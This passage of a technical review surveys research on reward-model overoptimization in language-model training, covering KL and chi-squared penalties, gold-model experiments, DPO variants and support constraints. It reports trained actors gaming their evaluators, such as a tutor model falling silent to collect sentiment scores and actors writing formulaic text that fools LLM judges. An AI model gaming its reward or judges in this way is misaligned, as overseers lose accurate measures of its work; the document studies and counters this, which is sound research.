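Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training an actor to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as β̂. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the actor's reward was the sum of these scores. The actor had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation, and its design prevented it from exceeding that budget.

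With a budget of 20, the actor used much of it early to establish a pattern in which the teacher said nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each time. Silence left room for many more replies, and the actor switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. With a budget of 10, it moved towards silence but couldn't always sustain it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the actor's in 85 per cent of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89 per cent at the larger.

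With a budget of 10, the actor could always behave in a way that β̂ does in only one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent like this even less often, so the actor was probably further from the human data than from the imitator, though they didn't measure this. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns despite a lower divergence per token, so a small average divergence per token doesn't rule out a complete change of behaviour.

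The experiment supports the claim that an actor can switch an imitator into a simple pattern by incurring a one-time penalty. It doesn't test step 3, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

### An imitator that asks for help

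The pessimistic algorithms that Li and colleagues tested give a low value to futures the data don't cover, while a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions the data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic too. Their imitator keeps the hypotheses that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

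Suppose two hypotheses remain. The first gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 and 0, and the second gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0 and 0.20. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, so A gets 0.50, B gets 0.30, and C and D get zero. With the remaining probability of 0.20, it asks a person what to do. If either hypothesis is the true β, the imitator never gives an action more probability than β does. An actor's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from β, so an upper limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from β.

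An earlier proof shows that requests for help become rare over time. But the exact method, like the ideal Bayesian one, is impossible to compute, and no language model has been trained this way. A group of separately trained imitators could approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might omit the hypothesis that matters. The method would also keep the actor from discovering good actions that people never take, and it would not prevent harmful actions found in the demonstrations.

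## Is overoptimizing a reward model the same problem?

The silent teacher was a language model exploiting a scoring program. In ordinary language-model training, the score comes from a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. Optimization favors outputs that the reward model scores too highly, just as it favors actions that an offline critic scores too highly. Reward models and offline critics differ in how their errors spread and in what could correct those errors.

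### A critic that keeps learning and a reward model that doesn't

Training usually starts from a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. People, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

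1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, now the actor, to raise the average of

R(x,y) − λ ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the starting model and λ the weight of the penalty. On average, the second term is λ times the actor's KL divergence from the starting model.

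A standard algorithm for this stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a critic, which predicts a response's final score from the part written so far. The reward model scores each new response the actor writes, and these scores correct the critic in a way that offline learning can't. Some newer algorithms have no critic. GRPO, for instance, compares each response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

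The reward model usually stays fixed while the actor trains against it. Suppose the four actions are four responses to one prompt, and the reward model gives them the scores in the first table. If the actor tries D, the reward model returns 15, and the critic correctly learns to predict 15. Only someone who read D could report that it is worth 1. The reward model is therefore the counterpart of the offline critic, even though the actor learns online.

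### The gold-model experiments

Measuring overoptimization takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

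The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, with the starting model's own score set to zero:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. It would fall back to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

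The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They expect the reinforcement learning curve to fail very close to the starting model, where the curve's slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it. The size of the actor mattered less than expected, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

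Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to make the same progress, so we can't use KL to compare how hard the two methods optimize. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak. In the four-action example, best-of-n sampling beat the KL-penalized policy, so which method does better probably depends on where the evaluator's errors are.

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline if the noise is normal and independent of the true value, because the true value then keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

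### Why a KL penalty resembled stopping early

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the actor had moved. At the same KL, a penalized actor scored higher on the small reward model than an unpenalized one but had no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

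Suppose an unpenalized run reaches its best gold score at a KL of 25 and then gets worse. A penalty that makes the run settle at 16 gives the gold score that the unpenalized run had at 16. Someone who could see the gold score would gain nothing from the penalty, because they could stop the unpenalized run at 25. In practice nobody sees it, and a penalized run that settles at 16 is much better than one that continues to 200. The penalty can therefore be useful even though it didn't improve the gold score at a given KL.

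The result may also depend on the settings, and Gao and colleagues had some evidence that it does. In all the runs, including those without a penalty, PPO itself discouraged large changes from one update to the next.

Later results fit this reading. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a reference model. Well-tuned KL-penalized training stayed stable and close to the starting model, while an objective that rewarded varied responses was fragile and overoptimized severely on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't repair the reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs work without a penalty. One of its examples uses rule-based rewards, where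 a program checks the answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards network weights where small changes have little effect on the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method beat a KL penalty in several kinds of language-model training.

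### When the gold model is fooled as well

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned from its scores. Some gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

Actors trained against the direct judges followed the 2022 pattern: their scores rose with the judge used in training and fell with the gold judge. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve performance. Actors trained against the reasoning judges got high gold scores, but by writing formulaic responses that exploited weaknesses the judges shared. The same approach also got high scores from GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. An actor with 8 billion parameters won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons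 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model.

This exposes a limit of all gold-model experiments, which measure the gap between two evaluators and miss any error they share. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their design left out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The actors in the new study found such a mismatch by training against a smaller judge, even though the researchers had already given the judges a rule against manipulative responses.

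The two kinds of judge also agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on ordinary responses after fine-tuning, yet they led to very different actors. As with the critic's small average error in the four-action example, accuracy on existing data helps little in predicting which errors an actor will find.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They start from the formula behind weighted regression, in which the best KL-penalized policy gives each response its starting probability times exp(R/λ), up to scaling. Solving this for the reward gives

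R(x,y) = λ ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Training can therefore adjust π until the implied rewards match people's preferences.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. The win rate again rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a weak penalty often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

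Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the fits give no reason to prefer either shape. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

These methods are the closest relatives of offline reinforcement learning, since in their basic form they learn from a fixed dataset and never sample new responses. Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure with an example that has three possible responses. Suppose the starting model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for each over the other. The loss is then lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely. This is true of a model that writes each of them half the time, and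 also of one that writes each of them 0.5 per cent of the time and the third response 99 per cent of the time. The third response resembles D in that no comparison in the data counts against it. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain over the starting model grows roughly as

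√min(log M, K)

The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it bounds the gain in two ways. One applies the KL bound from the section on errors inside the support to the true reward instead of the error, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K).

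The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data doesn't help to choose among the rest. Even a perfect choice can't do better than the best response compared. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, this limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

For σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is 4.2. Using ten times as many comparisons raises it only to 4.7. The KL budget at which the two limits meet rises from 8.7 to 11.0, so each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more KL.

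The formula levels off, while Gao's curves fall. The proof that the limit is achievable assumes an ideal reward model, one that scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a model too hard would use more KL than necessary but wouldn't lower the expected true reward. The decline in practice comes from reward models that give some unfamiliar responses higher scores than the evidence supports.

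Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The results therefore support very slow growth much more strongly than they support the square root in √log M. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise reversed a third of the labels.

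The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the starting model and did not train an actor. They also used the gold score to find each peak. Outside such an experiment, the formula shows how the KL budget should grow with the data, but not what the initial budget should be.

### Giving the reward model new data

Developers can correct a reward model the way an online critic is corrected, by having people compare the actor's latest responses and retraining the model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit, assuming that their coefficients stay the same and that distances add across rounds. Covering the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by bd ln k. Four rounds would add 1.39bd, and sixteen would add twice as much.

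In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization declined over the rounds, but most of the gains came in the first three, and a little remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the actor from the original model each round was the safest choice, because actors continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

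The correction therefore removes only some of the error, much as online DQN agents still overestimated their results. Correcting the reward model also takes more effort than correcting PPO's critic, because it requires new judgments from people, while the reward model can correct the critic thousands of times an hour.

### Where the comparison with the critic breaks down

An offline critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can build up. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, so its error on one response doesn't enter the training target for another. Its errors still spread, because a network that overrates one long answer will probably overrate others, but no feedback loop enlarges them. This makes a reward model easier to keep stable than an offline critic.

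The reward model also usually gives one score to a finished response, while a robot's critic scores every step. The four-action example fits the reward model better than the robot's critic because it involves a single decision. With a single score, there are no later states for errors to pass through. But the actor still writes the response one token at a time, so density ratios multiply across tokens as they do across a robot's steps.

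The most important difference is the reference point for the actor's distance. In offline reinforcement learning, staying near β keeps the actor where the critic has data. A language model's KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, and the reward model may have been trained on quite different responses. In Gao's experiments the comparisons came from the language model's own responses, so staying near the starting model roughly meant staying near the reward model's data. Liu and colleagues trained their judges only on responses from a pool of other models, so the actor's distance from its starting point was a poor guide to its distance from the judges' data.

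Suppose the reward model's comparisons covered A and D but never B. The reward model would probably score D low, correctly. B would be outside its training data, but a KL penalty would do little to keep the actor away from B, because the starting model writes it 38 per cent of the time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats overoptimization as extrapolation error and calls the distribution of the reward model's training responses the "behavior policy". A support constraint in the original sense would be defined by that distribution.

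### Should an actor search for high ratings at all?

All these methods leave the actor pursuing the evaluator's score and try to limit the damage. Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* against designs in which an actor searches for whatever a grader rates most highly. Such an actor has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, and the more plans it can consider, the more mistakes it will find. The grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could think of, which Turner considers a hopeless requirement.

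He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about what she would judge to be hard work. The two behave alike at first, but as they get smarter, only the second has a reason to study the flaws in her judgment.

In the same way, an AI that values diamonds would use that value to decide which plans are worth thinking about. It could foresee that looking for ways to fool itself would produce few diamonds, so it wouldn't look for them. Its values could be imprecise without being exploited, because nothing in the system would be searching for their weak points. Turner suggests building such an AI by fine-tuning a pretrained model, rewarding it when it collects diamonds.

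Critics replied that this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, because someone still has to give out the rewards. If the AI is rewarded during training for holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, it may come to value pictures. In Turner's favor, the grader now has to be right only about what the AI does in training, which is far less than every plan it might later invent. But the AI also decides for itself what counts as fooling itself, and it may consider a plan clever that its programmers would call an exploit.

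Another reply is that graders could be stronger than the argument assumes. A grader could be given the reasoning behind each plan, reject any plan to search for the grader's errors, and improve along with the actor. The planner could also keep to plans similar to those the grader was trained on, which is a support constraint. And planning against a learned evaluator may be the only option where there is no good behaviour to copy and little chance to practise, as is often the case in offline reinforcement learning.

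Turner objects to actors that aim for high ratings, not to the use of ratings in training. Best-of-n sampling closely fits that description, since the whole system selects whichever response scores highest. An actor trained by reinforcement learning may not aim for the rating. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, yet the gold score still fell. Training had led the actor to overrated responses without the actor aiming for high ratings, so giving an AI better motives would not by itself make a flawed reward model safe to train against.

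## Do support constraints reduce overoptimization of reward models?

A language model gives every token some probability at every step, so every possible response is in its support under the strict definition. A support constraint therefore excludes no responses unless it includes a threshold.

The threshold has to apply to single tokens rather than to whole responses. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, even though nothing in it is unusual. But a rule for tokens becomes stricter as responses get longer. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, 39 per cent of 500-token responses sampled from the model will contain at least one of those tokens.

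### Support in the reward model's data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* presents a method built on such a threshold, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO). Here β is the next-token distribution of the reward model's training responses, not of the starting model. BSPO enforces it through the critic's target:

- r + γE_π[Q̂(s′,a′)] if β(a|s) > 0
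- Q_min otherwise

The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, a is the next token, and Q_min is the lowest possible return. This rule, like Supported Value Regularization, lowers only the values of unsupported actions, so the actor still picks C in the four-action example with a threshold of 0.01.

A supported token can also lose value, but only if the actor tends to follow it with unsupported ones. Once the actor uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training. The actor then provably keeps improving until it reaches the supported policy that is best according to the reward model, so the proof does not protect against C.

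The method needs an estimate of β. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a score output. To estimate β, the researchers gave their model, ScoreLM, both outputs. They trained it to predict preferences and, with a weight of 0.01, the next token in the training responses. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as standard reward models, and training the actor with it took few extra computing resources.

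### How BSPO performed

The main experiments follow the gold-model design. An 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. The actor was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared BSPO with five alternatives:

- PPO with no KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
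- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy's score near the level where earlier runs began to overoptimize
- an ensemble of four proxies that uses the lowest score
- an ensemble of four proxies that subtracts a penalty for disagreement

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. When the conventional methods overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply, but it stayed low under BSPO. Responses from plain PPO and the disagreement ensemble also drifted towards the maximum length, while BSPO's did not.

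The researchers then varied the strength of the KL penalty. BSPO moved further from the starting model without overoptimizing, while the KL-penalized actors failed at shorter distances. In the researchers' view, this is because the region around the starting model only partly overlaps with the region where the reward model is reliable. But the published algorithm uses a KL penalty as well as the support rule, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement.

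Another experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference labels, with GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often each actor's responses beat the starting model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest of four scores | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO ended up worse than the model it started from. BSPO was still improving when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have declined later. BSPO also kept its advantage in gold-model runs with a smaller preference dataset and with noise in 15 per cent of the proxy's labels.

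### One comparison in four is still wrong

The researchers also measured how well the support boundary separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. They collected actors' responses during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained any unsupported token. The table shows how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response in three training runs, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

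| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The proxy was clearly less reliable outside the support, where it did only somewhat better than guessing. Inside the support, it was about as accurate as on its ordinary test data, but it still got about one pair in four wrong.

If half of an actor's responses are unsupported, the figures from the first run imply that the proxy and the gold model disagree on 33 per cent of all pairs. Replacing every unsupported response with a supported one would lower this to 24 per cent, so almost three quarters of the disagreements would remain. The 24 per cent figure also comes from actors that were free to leave the support. Confining an actor to the support would concentrate all its optimization on the errors inside, which could raise the error rate there. BSPO's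 rising gold score suggests that this did little harm in these runs.

Some of the gap between the columns may have other causes. Unsupported responses became more common during training, so they come disproportionately from later, more heavily optimized versions of the actor. PPO's responses also grew longer, and longer responses are more likely to include a rare token, so the proxy's errors may be due to length as much as to unfamiliar wording.

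### Setting the threshold

The researchers used a threshold of 0.0001, partly because ScoreLM's estimates of β contain errors. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also prevented overoptimization, so the method works across a hundredfold range, but the researchers found that range by watching the gold score. The actor improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001. They suspect that the highest threshold rules out some ordinary tokens and the lowest lets in some unfamiliar ones. The value assigned to unsupported tokens mattered much less, as long as it was below every real value.

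The BSPO paper acknowledges several limits. Human preferences vary more than a gold model's. The method assumes the reward model is well trained and can't correct one that has learned the wrong preferences. If a prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's data, it may have no supported response. Its experiments also used only one reward model at a time, although some developers combine several.

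### Charging more for large ratios

A threshold treats all tokens above it alike, whereas a chi-squared penalty grows with the density ratio. CQL applies such a penalty implicitly. Huang and colleagues had argued that chi-squared divergence is better than KL for judging where an evaluator can be trusted, and they then used it in a training method called χPO.

χPO changes one line of DPO. If z = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is a response's density ratio, DPO treats λ ln z as the response's reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. χPO uses λ(z + ln z). Compare a response that becomes ten times as likely with one whose probability stays the same. DPO's implied rewards for the two differ by 2.3λ, and χPO's by 11.3λ. For a response that becomes a hundred times as likely, the differences are 4.6λ and 103.6λ. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities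 to exactly zero, and the reward can't then be worked out from the policy.

In the four-action example, we can calculate the best policy under each penalty, with β as the starting model and the critic's estimates as the reward model's scores.

| λ | KL: chance of C | KL: true value | KL and chi-squared: chance of C | KL and chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 5.52 | 6% | 6.02 |
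| 0.5 | 74% | 3.30 | 10% | 6.23 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 21% | 5.95 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2.00 | 38% | 5.08 |

Both policies take C more often as the penalty weakens, but with chi-squared added there is a slow decline instead of a sudden collapse. Adding chi-squared also addresses the problem that a language model gives every response a nonzero probability. If the starting model gives D a probability of one in 10,000, the KL-penalized policy at λ = 1 takes D 33 per cent of the time, compared with 0.08 per cent when chi-squared is added.

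### What χPO guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a well-chosen λ, χPO falls short of any other policy by at most an amount of order

V e^(2R) √(C ln|Π| / n)

Here C is the other policy's average density ratio, R is the highest possible true reward, V is a limit on the differences between implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. C is the most important of these because χPO competes with every policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others poorly, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

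The bound is too loose to predict a real model's performance, since e^(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5. The best λ also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. The bound assumes that the compared responses came from the starting model and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single hidden score for each response. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind, even with only two candidate descriptions of their preferences.

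For a practical test, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with baseline summaries. The table shows win rates averaged over three training runs.

| λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
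| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The weak penalty ruined DPO but not χPO. At DPO's usual setting, λ = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between them is well within the variation between runs. With more training at that λ, χPO also fell from 56.5 to 48.0 per cent. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO. Comparing the two at the same λ also favours χPO, because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, which keeps the actor closer to the starting model.

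### A tighter bound that was hard to use

Some preference datasets record which response is preferred and by how much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, extended DPO to use these rating gaps. Their bound for the KL version depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy. When they add a chi-squared penalty, the bound depends instead on how well the data cover the best policy, which is a much weaker requirement. But they found that the penalty can make training numerically unstable, and the versions they tested on language models use KL alone.

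Large density ratios may explain the instability. If an actor makes each of 200 tokens 5 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, while its logarithm is only 9.8. Huang and colleagues limit this effect by clipping the difference between two responses' implied rewards.

The KL versions did well on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged one of them, RDPO, the best method in three of six comparisons and second or third in the others. Viano and colleagues also swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30 per cent of the data. RDPO's performance fell quickly when it was set to rely heavily on the ratings, and hardly changed when it was set to rely on them less. Better feedback can therefore improve results without changing the KL penalty, but these experiments don't show whether chi-squared training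 works at this scale.

### Penalizing the states an actor visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalize an actor for diverging from a reference policy in its occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions it encounters over time, because small changes add up over many decisions. One of their test environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, with a flawed reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An actor can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every dose looks normal, and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

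They assume that the flawed reward, or proxy, has a correlation of r with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. For any policy that stays within the base policy's support, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, and χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. In the four-action example, the critic's estimates and the true values correlate at 0.59 under β. The formula guarantees that always taking B improves on β by at least 0.11, and the actual improvement is 1.30. For an actor that always takes C, the formula allows a loss of up to 5.0, and the actual loss is 3.7. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give such a guarantee in general.

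They tested the idea in five environments where optimizing the proxy alone makes the true reward collapse. In one, a few self-driving cars raise the average speed on a highway by blocking the on-ramp. The actor doesn't have access to the true reward in training. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
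|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the glucose and pandemic environments, penalties on actions prevented the collapse but did not really improve on the base policy. The penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ, but it recovered little of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation, where an actor trained on the true reward scored −2.65.

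Basing the penalty on states alone gave mixed results. It worked better in the pandemic simulation, but in the traffic simulation the chi-squared version barely beat the base policy, and the KL version's results varied enormously between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to estimate the occupancy ratios with a classifier trained to distinguish the actor's states from the base policy's, so the classifier's accuracy limits how well the penalty works. They used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength.

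In the language-model test, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The test has no separate result for states because the whole response counts as one decision. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between states and actions to matter once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools, where early actions determine what the model sees later.

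### Pessimism without further training

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method could do if, like best-of-n, it can only sample responses from the starting model and look up their scores and probabilities. Let C be the average density ratio of the policy it tries to match, and MSE the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's responses. For any such method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which it falls short by at least

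¼ √(C × MSE)

With C = 50 and the example's MSE of 0.98, that is 1.75. More samples can't remove this loss, because it comes from the reward model's errors and the starting model's coverage.

Best-of-n can match the limit if n is well chosen and the target policy's largest density ratio, not just its average ratio, is small. Best-of-n performs worse once n passes a critical value. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that aims for the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. It uses rejection sampling, which draws responses and accepts each with a chosen probability.

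In the four-action example with a penalty weight of 0.3, the target policy has density ratios of 0 for A, 2.33 for B and 5.67 for C. The sampler draws from β and draws again after each rejection. It always accepts C, accepts B 41 per cent of the time and never accepts A. This produces the policy that CQL's penalty favours at the same weight, which has a true value of 6.43. Extra draws make the sampler more likely to accept an action but don't change this policy. Best-of-100 has a true value of 2.66.

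Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several starting models and the OASST reward model. With best-of-n, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score stayed high. Accuracy did not fall with pessimistic sampling, and the score eventually stopped rising. Across their wider set of tasks, pessimistic sampling sometimes reached higher peak performance than best-of-n.

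The level at which performance settles still depends on the penalty. In the example, a weight of 0.03 gives a true value of 3.58, well below β's 5.70. Performance at this weight would be just as steady when the number of samples grew, so a developer can't conclude from steadiness alone that the penalty is strong enough.
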